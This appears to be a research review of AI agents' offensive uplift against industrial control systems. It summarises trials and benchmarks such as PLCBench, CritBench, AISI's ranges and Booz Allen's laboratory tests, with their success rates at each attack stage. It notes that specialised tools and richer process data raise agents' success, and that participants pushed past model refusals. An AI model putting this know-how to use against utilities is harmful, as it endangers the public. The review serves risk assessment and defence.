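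Agents could strengthen this dependence. If thousands of attackers use the same model, one gap in its knowledge may stop them all at the same stage, and an update that closes the gap could help them all at once. Such a change would be hard to predict from past attack rates.

### Published models of cyber risk

SaferAI has published quantitative models that build on multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds the resulting harm to this calculation and estimates each term separately, because AI could affect any of them. Historical data are scarce, so many of the figures come from a modified Delphi process, a structured way of collecting and revising experts' estimates.

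*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* represents each attack scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which the chance of one event can depend on others. The network can include the dependence between events that simple multiplication ignores, if someone can estimate how strong it is.

Researchers also need to convert test scores into these probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method by Murray, who showed security experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. For each level of ability, the experts estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. This links a benchmark to a risk, but only through expert judgement, and experts can misjudge which tasks are difficult for AI, as Irregular's difficulty ratings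 showed.

Experts' estimates are probably weakest for physical effects, where they have the fewest cases to learn from. If their estimates for the last stage of the invented chain ranged from 0.02 to 0.2, the overall chance would range from 0.36% to 3.6%. Better measurements of the other four stages would not narrow that tenfold range.

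## Do less skilled people gain from AI help?

Agents would add attackers if they mostly helped newcomers, and would make existing attackers more effective if they mostly helped professionals. The best evidence on who gains comes from trials in cybersecurity and biology, which have to be used in place of trials on industrial equipment.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research institute, to study lower-skilled attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 participants equally into groups with and without access to AI. Some were novices and others were technical users, including people with some background in security. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants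 had eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, operating systems and software flaws, which formed three complete attack chains.

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain, whatever their skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, which would fit the idea that AI evens out differences in skill.

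Chance alone could easily produce the 13-point difference between gains of 18 and 5 points. A rough calculation assumes that the participants split evenly between two skill tiers, giving about 39 people in each of four groups, and that about half of each group finished the chain. The 95% margin of error would then be about 22 points on each gain and about 31 points on the difference between them.

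Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Comparing only the people who finished also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helps weaker novices finish, they may lower the AI group's average speed, so the speed-up for any one novice could be more than 2.2 times.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the models seemed to give people some mix of basic skills and motivation. With AI help, a real newcomer who would otherwise have given up after an hour might keep going, so the researchers warn security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. But on the harder chains, hardly anyone got through the later stages.

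Half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those participants (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals made participants less efficient, so an open-weight model with its refusals removed might have helped them more.

### The same challenges with an agent

A trial with 39 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is at least about 30 percentage points. The RAND trial could therefore have missed an increase of 10 or 15 points in newcomers' success rate. An increase of that size would matter a great deal if it also applied to real attacks.

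The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND superseded its result a month after publishing it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to get around stalled processes.

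Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do tasks that defeated novices and technical users in 2025. That is probably right for these challenges. But the researchers ran the agent themselves, so the retest doesn't show how many newcomers could install it or would notice when it had stalled. The targets also had no one defending them, and in one case a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target.

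The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them as an agent that could carry out the work, whereas the people in the trial had chatbots and had to act on the advice themselves. Because both things changed at once, RAND's results can't show how much each contributed.

### Written tasks in biology

Researchers have run more human trials in biology than in cybersecurity, and the largest gains come from work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest reported gain on a single benchmark was about fourfold, so the overall figure is unlikely to be a simple average of the eight.

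Experts had answered questions from four of the benchmarks without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and nobody tested experts with AI. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with a model can outperform an unassisted expert under those conditions, but it doesn't show that novices gain more from AI than experts do.

The models often did better alone than the novices using them, which means a synergy ratio S below 1. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, so complete beginners might have fallen even further short of what the models could do alone.

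AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for writing laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group's success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 34%, or 3.4 times as high; at 50%, it would be about 82%, or 1.6 times as high.

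### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site tested whether gains like these carry over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, three of which made up the core sequence. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so safeguards interfered less than in RAND's trial.

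Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The pooled estimate is more informative than the main result, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

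Partial progress gave a clearer sign that AI helped. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and on one task, people with AI finished about six days sooner. As in RAND's onboarding trial, AI got more people started and further along, but it didn't get significantly more of them to the end.

The result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had made predictions, and METR (2026) reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people, so they evidently thought skill was one barrier among several.

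AISI is more positive about AI in the laboratory, reporting that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had no model. More determined people may also both ask the model more questions and succeed more often, so heavier use may not have caused the success. In Active Site's trial, the researchers checked one task for this link and found that heavier use did not predict success.

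### Why written tasks show larger gains

The trials measured different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast between written and practical work is large.

| Trial | Task | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AISI | Writing a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task, possibly no gain |
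| Aguirre and colleagues | Easiest cyberattack chain | 18 points for novices, 5 for technical users |

A novice can score well on a written task by copying a model's answer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the model's advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes a ten-person pilot, treats the skill needed for complex procedures as one of the main barriers facing novices. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that participants wanted demonstrations.

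Hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, because RAND's challenges took place entirely on computers and AI still made little difference to who finished them. RAND's challenges and Active Site's core sequence were both long, and people had to get every stage right. Suppose a task has five stages and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%. The chance of finishing the whole task rises 2.5-fold, from 3.1% to 7.8%, but a trial with 77 people per group would usually miss a difference that small. Some of the apparent gap between written and practical work may therefore come from low completion rates rather than from AI helping less with practical work.

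The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The reanalysis covered a task in which people had to choose components and a method on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis had credited 56 of the 77 people in the AI group with requesting the right components, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones.

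According to their laboratory notebooks, only 33 of the 56 participants used the right components in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 with a workable plan and 21% of all 56. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. But much of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was a failure in computer-based work, where models have improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

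Novices may not know enough to recognise such errors or ask a useful follow-up question. But inexperience does not fully explain the gap either. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Operators at a pumping station can control many of the pumps and valves from a computer, so an agent with a connection could operate them as well as give advice. A trial in which people program hardware therefore resembles work at the station more closely than a trial in which they write essays or do laboratory work.

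### A robot that fetches a ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a harmless test of this kind. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Only one team could use Claude. Both had to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then through software they wrote themselves, and finally without a person steering.

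The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest method because of incorrect information online, until the organisers gave them a hint. Without the hint, the gap would probably have been wider.

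The team without Claude wrote a working control program sooner, although the other team's program was easier to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. At one point that team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, with the other team's table less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

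Only two teams were compared, so one unusually good or bad team could account for much of the difference. The staff also used Claude every day, and those who had to work without it said it felt strange. People who weren't used to working with Claude might have shown a smaller gap.

Anthropic's researchers had checked beforehand that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. A follow-up with the same title, by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), repeated most of those tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The times below cover the four tasks that both human teams had finished, and the line counts cover all the code each produced.

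| | Time for four tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. Its times were fairly consistent over three trials. A newcomer who used Opus 4.7 in the same way would not need to understand how to connect to the robot, which had been the hardest part for the team without Claude.

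Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using the manufacturer's controller could fetch the ball after some practice, by watching it and correcting each movement. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers also programmed the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software, but have not yet shown this.

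The result fits the view that reaching equipment is easier than making it do something precise. But a robot with a published interface is a much simpler target than a water system, and this robot had no defenses to keep the model out.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

RAND's estimates suggest that novices gain more from AI help, but results from a hacking contest suggest that skilled teams do. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour, 36-challenge event run by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box. The analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less skilled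 teams had weaker results.

The contest was much larger than RAND's trial, but teams registered as human-only or AI-assisted. Nothing in the published design suggests random assignment, so the elite AI-assisted teams might have been better to begin with. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in showing that skilled people remain valuable. The contest is weak evidence about the size of the gain, but it shows that a novice with an agent won't necessarily catch up with an expert who has one.

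The two findings can both be right, because who gains more depends on how much of the task the agent can do. Suppose a task has two halves. Newcomers have a 10% chance of completing each half and experts have a 70% chance, so 1% of newcomers and 49% of experts finish. An agent that does the first half perfectly but can't help with the second raises these figures to 10% and 70%. Newcomers gain 9 percentage points and experts gain 21, although the uplift ratio U is 10 for newcomers and 1.4 for experts. If the agent can do both halves, everyone finishes, and newcomers gain more by either measure.

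In RAND's retest, the agent appears to have done both halves of the job, whereas in the robot experiment it did the early work and someone with robotics experience had to finish. At a pumping station, an agent that can reach the controls but doesn't understand the plant would raise an experienced control engineer's chance of success by more percentage points than a newcomer's. Newcomers could still account for more of the added attacks if there were enough of them. If the example had a thousand newcomers and fifty experts, this agent would add about 90 successes among newcomers and about 10 among experts.

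Active Site's trial can't compare novices with experts, because it recruited only novices. Among them, prior biology experience did not measurably change how much AI helped on the one task the researchers examined. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original work is harder to define.

### A trial that would settle the question

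A convincing trial would use current agents instead of chatbots and would include newcomers, people with general computing skills and experienced control engineers. Some people in each group would have an agent, and the rest would have only ordinary tools. The agent would also attempt the tasks alone. The equipment could be a small water system with real controllers, pumps and tanks that participants could break without serious consequences. A harmless goal might be to find a fault and restore a steady water level. Researchers would record separately whether people connected to the equipment, worked out what it did and controlled it as intended.

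Participants would need weeks rather than RAND's eight hours, so that newcomers had time to learn to use an agent and recover from its mistakes. Active Site gave participants four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. A longer trial could measure whether more practice helped. Sperisen and colleagues also want future tests to include active defenders, who could detect an intruder and respond.

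Comparing gains between skill levels takes many more people than measuring the gain at one level. If the true gains were 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, as RAND estimated, researchers would need about 460 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,800 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But current agents may have made the difference much larger. If an agent raised the success rate of newcomers from 5% to 85% and that of engineers from 60% to 90%, fewer than 20 people per group would probably be enough. A small pilot could show which case is closer to the truth before anyone pays for a large trial.

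Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies released four models while the study was running. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes a trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmark tests for models released in between. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes shared libraries of standard tasks as one emerging solution, which would save each team from building its own. A shared water rig could serve the same purpose, and repeating the same tasks on it would show whether newcomers were catching up.

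Running a trial every six months is useful only if developers can act on the results. If a trial showed that newcomers could control the pumps using a closed model, the model's developer could tighten its safeguards. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to take place before release.

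## Can agents turn network access into physical effects?

The human trials described so far involved no industrial controllers, but in 2026 several groups tested agents on controllers, simulated plants and, in one laboratory, a robotic arm. The agents' success rates range from a few per cent to 100%, partly because the groups defined success very differently.

### An accepted command is not yet an effect

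Suppose an agent sends a pumping station's controller a command to stop a pump, and the controller confirms that it has stored the new value. The pump may keep running. On its next cycle, the controller's program may replace the agent's value with one it calculates from the water level, or the agent may have changed a value that the program never uses. Even if the pump stops, a backup pump or a full tank may keep the water flowing.

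Testers therefore have to measure the water level as well as the controller's reply. They can't rely on the agent's account, because agents can be wrong about what they have achieved, or on the operators' screens, because an intruder may have altered them. The best evidence is a separate record of the physical process, stored where the agent can't change it.

### How PLCBench works

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a test around such a record. The researchers, from universities in China and Britain, connected four commercial controllers to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heating process, a vessel in which both level and temperature matter, and a set of four linked tanks. The simulation sends sensor readings to the real controller, the controller's program selects an action, and the simulation calculates how the tank or heater would respond. Engineers call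 this *hardware in the loop*. The controller behaves much as it would in a plant, but nothing can overflow or burn.

The agent began with a network connection to the controller, so the test did not cover breaking in. Zhou and colleagues gave the agent the controller's address, a description of the process and a harmful state to bring about, such as an overfull tank. The agent could also check a limited set of process readings. It had to work out how the controller communicated, which stored values mattered and how the control program would react. Each attempt, or episode, ended after at most 100 actions or one hour.

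The researchers first checked that broken equipment or an impossible goal would not explain an agent's failure. They ran every combination of controller and process for an hour without interference to confirm that the process stayed normal, then used a script written with full knowledge of the set-up to confirm that the goal was achievable. Five models each made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations, for a total of 240 episodes. The researchers reset the controller and the process between episodes so that no model could build on another's progress, as one had in RAND's retest.

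Zhou and colleagues divided progress into six stages and hid them from the agents. A program with fixed rules, not a language model, decided which stages each agent had reached, using records of network traffic, controller values and the simulated process.

| Stage | What the agent had to do | Episodes, of 240 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find the controller's communication service | 191 | 80% |
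| Reading | Obtain valid data from the controller | 142 | 74% |
| Writing | Get the controller to accept a change | 141 | 99% |
| Manipulation | Change a value that the control loop uses | 137 | 97% |
| Disruption | Keep the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Impact | Meet the whole goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

The agents sustained the intended effect in 75 episodes (31.3%). Counting accepted commands instead would have given 141 successes, nearly twice as many.

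Most failures happened at two points. In 98 episodes, the agent stopped before it had any valid communication with the controller. In half of these it never found the right service, and in the other half it found the service but couldn't read any data. In another 62 episodes, the agent changed something the process depended on but didn't sustain the result it was aiming for. Only five episodes failed between these two points. But the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, so how easily agents went from reading data to writing it is weak evidence about plants that restrict who can change what.

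### One model and the other four

The overall rate of 31.3% is an average over five models that performed very differently.

| Model | Successful episodes, of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, of 16 | Combinations with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

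GPT 5.5 produced more than half of the successes. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 episodes, or 19%. The best score matters more than the average for a saboteur who can choose a model. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so a low score may partly reflect a model's safeguards.

Agents read valid data from two of the controllers in 118 of 120 episodes. They did so from the other two in only 24 of 120, and all 24 were by GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. On one of these harder controllers, every agent found the service, but most could not work out how to use it. Forty of the 48 episodes that stopped at that point had used all 100 actions, so a larger budget might have helped, as it did on AISI's corporate ranges. Each controller communicated in a different way, so the researchers can't tell whether the communication method or something else about the device caused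 the difficulty.

GPT 5.5's results don't fit well with industrial security specialists' argument that controlling the process is harder than reaching the controller. The model changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 episodes and sustained the goal in 38 of those 40, so eight of its ten failures came before it had influenced the process. The other models' results fit the argument better, since those models sustained the goal in only 37 of the 97 episodes in which they changed a relevant value.

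The processes were much simpler than a working plant, though, and agents succeeded less often as the processes became more complicated. In episodes where an agent changed a relevant value, it succeeded 25 of 34 times with the single tank and 11 of 33 times with the four linked tanks. In the four-tank task, the agent had to overfill one tank while holding another within a middle range. Every change affected more than one tank, and a refinery has far more connections of this kind.

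The agents also had an unusually good chance to learn, because they could change a value, watch the response and try again with nobody there to notice. Zhou and colleagues conclude that capable agents can now recover some of the plant-specific knowledge that attackers once needed in advance. The results reasonably support this conclusion for small processes with accurate sensor readings and no staff, but it is less certain for a pumping station with a faulty level sensor and an operator who responds to alarms.

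Thirty seconds is also a short time. It rules out a momentary flicker, but a tank that stays too full for that long may cause no harm. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the effects would damage equipment or spread to the rest of a plant.

### What richer feedback changed

To find out why agents failed after gaining influence over a process, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 episodes and gave the agent more information. They used the two easier controllers and left out the single tank. The agent could now also see intermediate physical readings, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent behaviour. It still could not see the control program or the meaning of the controller's stored values.

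The additional readings made almost no difference to the early stages, which the agents were already passing. Among episodes in which an agent changed a relevant value, the share that reached the goal rose by about 20 percentage points, from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain would be about 5 to 34 points.

The gain from the extra readings suggests that in many failed attempts the agent could have worked out what to do but couldn't see enough of what was happening. Extra readings should have helped very little if the agents had failed only because they didn't understand tanks and heaters. Part of the barrier is therefore a lack of information about the process, and an intruder may find that information on the same network as the controls. The extra readings didn't remove the whole barrier, because 32 of the 89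 attempts that had them still failed. They may also have reduced how much the agents had to work out for themselves, and an experienced control engineer might have succeeded with the original set.

Detailed monitoring data can help an intruder who can also change a utility's settings. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping permission to view the process separate from permission to alter it. Operators would still have their readings, but someone who broke into a monitoring system would not automatically be able to alter the process.

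In a second comparison, the researchers tested the communication barrier by replacing the four physical controllers with a software controller that used one common method of communication for all four processes. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60 episodes, compared with 57% of episodes on the physical controllers, and sustained the goal in half of the 60. Among episodes in which agents changed a relevant value, the success rate was about the same as before (50% against 55%), so the common interface seems to have removed the first barrier without affecting the second.

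The effect of removing that barrier depends on the model. If GPT 5.5 could always communicate with the controller, and succeeded as often as it did in the runs where it could communicate, its overall success rate would rise from 79% to 95%. For the other four models together, the rate would double, from 19% to 38%. Both figures assume that the agents would find the processes no harder on the difficult controllers, but they show how much good communication software could help an attacker with a weaker model.

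### The difference that tools make

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) measured the value of such software directly. Its 81 tasks concern digital substations, where a power grid uses networked devices to change voltages and switch circuits. In 30 tasks the agent interprets configuration files, in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic, and in the remaining 21 it works with a live device, which the researchers emulate in software.

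Each model attempted the tasks with general computing tools, and again with a set of specialised tools called CritLayer. CritLayer turns complicated industrial communication into simple functions with clearly structured replies, so an agent no longer needs to guess how to phrase a request or work out what an unfamiliar response means.

With general tools alone, the strongest model, GPT-5.1, scored 95.7% on configuration files and 85.0% on recorded traffic but only 60.1% on live devices. It could evidently handle the vocabulary of substations and read their documents. Live devices were harder because they change as the agent acts, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already done. The specialised tools had their largest effect on the live tasks.

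| Model | Live tasks, general tools | Live tasks, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did much better with the specialised tools than GPT-5.1 did without them. The tools also changed how the models ranked. With general tools, the small GPT-5 nano beat both Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 on live tasks, but with specialised tools it came last. A tester who used only general tools would have misjudged which models were most concerning.

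A score therefore describes a model together with its tools, and the same model may become more dangerous without any change to its parameters. A newcomer probably couldn't write a substation toolkit, but once a specialist has written one, anyone who obtains a copy can use it with any available model. Developers who test a model before release can't know what tools will exist a year later, so a low score with basic tools is weak evidence that the model will remain safe.

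Keppler and colleagues write that agents consistently struggled with tasks that required them to alter a device's state, yet in the table GPT-5.1 scores 98.1% on live-device tasks with the specialised tools. There were only 21 such tasks, so it failed the equivalent of less than half a task in an average run. Their statement may refer mainly to weaker models or to attempts without the tools. The gain from the tools is large for every model, so it is a safer finding than any single score.

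CritBench also doesn't measure physical effects. The researchers check the emulated device's internal state through a separate channel, so an agent can't pass by just claiming success. But the device isn't connected to a power grid. If an agent opens a simulated circuit breaker, the test records that the breaker is open, but not whether a neighbourhood would lose power or get it by another route. The equivalent stage in PLCBench is manipulation. Agents reached it in 137 episodes, and only 75 of those led to the intended effect.

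### Starting further from the controls

In PLCBench and CritBench, the agent starts with a connection to its target. AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and includes computer systems that the attacker has to get through first.

The first results, reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, were poor. The most recent models AISI tested, released up to February 2026, completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. AISI still considered this progress because earlier models had not completed any steps reliably.

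By May 2026, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. No model had done so before. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-IT part of the range.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The same version completed the longer corporate range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so these results don't establish that industrial systems are twice as hard for the model as office networks.

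It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better industrial skills. A model that gets better at ordinary computer networks will reach the later steps more often, even if it is no better with industrial equipment. AISI could test this by starting some runs at the industrial part. If the older models did well from there, their earlier scores would have reflected weaker skills on ordinary networks. If they still failed, the new version would probably have gained industrial skills as well.

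AISI builds vulnerabilities into its ranges, so Cooling Tower provides little evidence about how often a real utility has a route attackers could use to reach its controls, or whether the utility's equipment would behave like the simulation.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that does a lot of security work, used physical equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitates a manufacturing plant. The lab has hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system for operators, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network is divided into zones, as a factory's would be.

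The agents met all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In one run, an agent breached the network's outer boundary and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. In the last test, an agent found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

The operators told the agents which parts of the network they could work in and gave them some general direction, but no engineering documents or industrial guidance. The agents also recovered from mistakes. In one test, an agent's first change had no effect on the operators' displays. The agent noticed, worked out why, and succeeded with a second approach.

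Firewalls, separation between zones and protective software slowed the agents or blocked particular actions, but the agents often found another way. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting on the equipment prevented an agent from starting a motor remotely.

Human involvement also makes these results harder to interpret. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the agents had to obtain human approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect, which was a sensible rule in a room with a moving robot. If the supervisors turned down unpromising ideas as well as unsafe ones, some of the skill behind the attack was theirs rather than the agents'. A newcomer acting alone would not have to wait for approval, but would also have nobody to prevent an error like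 the one that permanently disabled a controller in Forescout's experiment.

Moving the arm was a real physical effect, not a simulated one. It differs from keeping a tank overfull because the tank's controller continually acts to restore the normal level, while the arm goes where the agent sends it once the agent has control. The movement was also controlled and harmless. Someone who wanted to break the arm, or the product in front of it, would need to know more about what the arm was doing there.

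AISI repeated one task many times, so its 12 out of 12 is a success rate of 100% on that task. Booz Allen's eight out of eight refers to eight different objectives, and meeting an objective once doesn't show how often an agent would meet it again. Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary. It has not named the two models it used, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or tell whether the public can use those models.

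According to Help Net Security, the agents mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but they combined in a single run work that used to take several specialists and days of effort. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this would be throughput uplift for a team that already has the specialists and might be capability uplift for a team that doesn't. Measuring either would require a baseline from people attempting the same objectives without AI.

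Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes one of the company's products, Vellox Labs Guile, which leads attackers' AI agents towards decoys. Customers have more reason to buy it if they believe such agents can reach their machinery.

### Planning an attack without carrying it out

Frenos, an industrial security company, ran a narrower test in October 2026 of whether models could plan an attack. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, the researchers gave each model information about a target, the access an attacker already had, the possible actions and the objective. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers then checked in simulation whether that sequence would have reached the objective.

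The ten models were six leading ones, two American open-weight models and two foreign open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* lists 16,980 tests: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best leading models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Other three leading models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
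| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The headline figure of about 90% therefore applies to three models out of ten. Yeni Şafak's claim that differences in safeguards explain the gap between commercial and open-weight models is doubtful. Stronger safeguards would lower a model's score by making it refuse more often, yet the best commercial models scored highest. Safeguards might explain why three of the leading models did so badly, but outsiders can't check because Frenos has not named any of the models.

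Frenos distinguishes *coverage*, the share of attack paths that a model found at least once, from *consistency*, the share of its attempts that succeeded. A model that finds a path in one of ten tries has covered it with a consistency of 10%. Coverage may be enough for an attacker with a good simulation of the plant, who can test ten plans and keep the one that works. An attacker who has to test plans on the plant itself needs consistency, because each failure may alert the staff.

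An agent with a correct plan could still often fail to produce a physical effect. Suppose a plan has five steps and an agent can carry out each one 80% of the time. If the agent produces a correct plan in 90% of attempts, it would complete the attack about 29% of the time (0.9 × 0.8⁵). That rate would be higher if the agent could revise its plan after a setback, and lower if it faced an alert security team. The Frenos study provides no figures for either case because its models only planned attacks.

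The planning task was also easier than planning from scratch, because the researchers supplied facts that an attacker would first have to discover. Even so, models left out critical steps in some plans or assumed access they didn't have. But Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, said the researchers had used a fairly simple set-up and that better supporting software could have improved the results (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). CritBench's results make that plausible.

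Frenos, too, sells a related product. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes the company's business as simulated penetration testing for industrial systems, which is close to what the study asked the models to do. Frenos knows the work well, and it gains if utilities think they need more of this testing.

### Which tests come closest to a real plant

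The table ranks the five tests by realism, with the most realistic first.

| Test | Equipment | Where the agent started | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Real controllers, motor drive and robotic arm | Outside the plant's network | Meeting an objective, with human approval |
| PLCBench | Real controllers, simulated process | Connected to a controller | Holding the process in a harmful state for 30 seconds |
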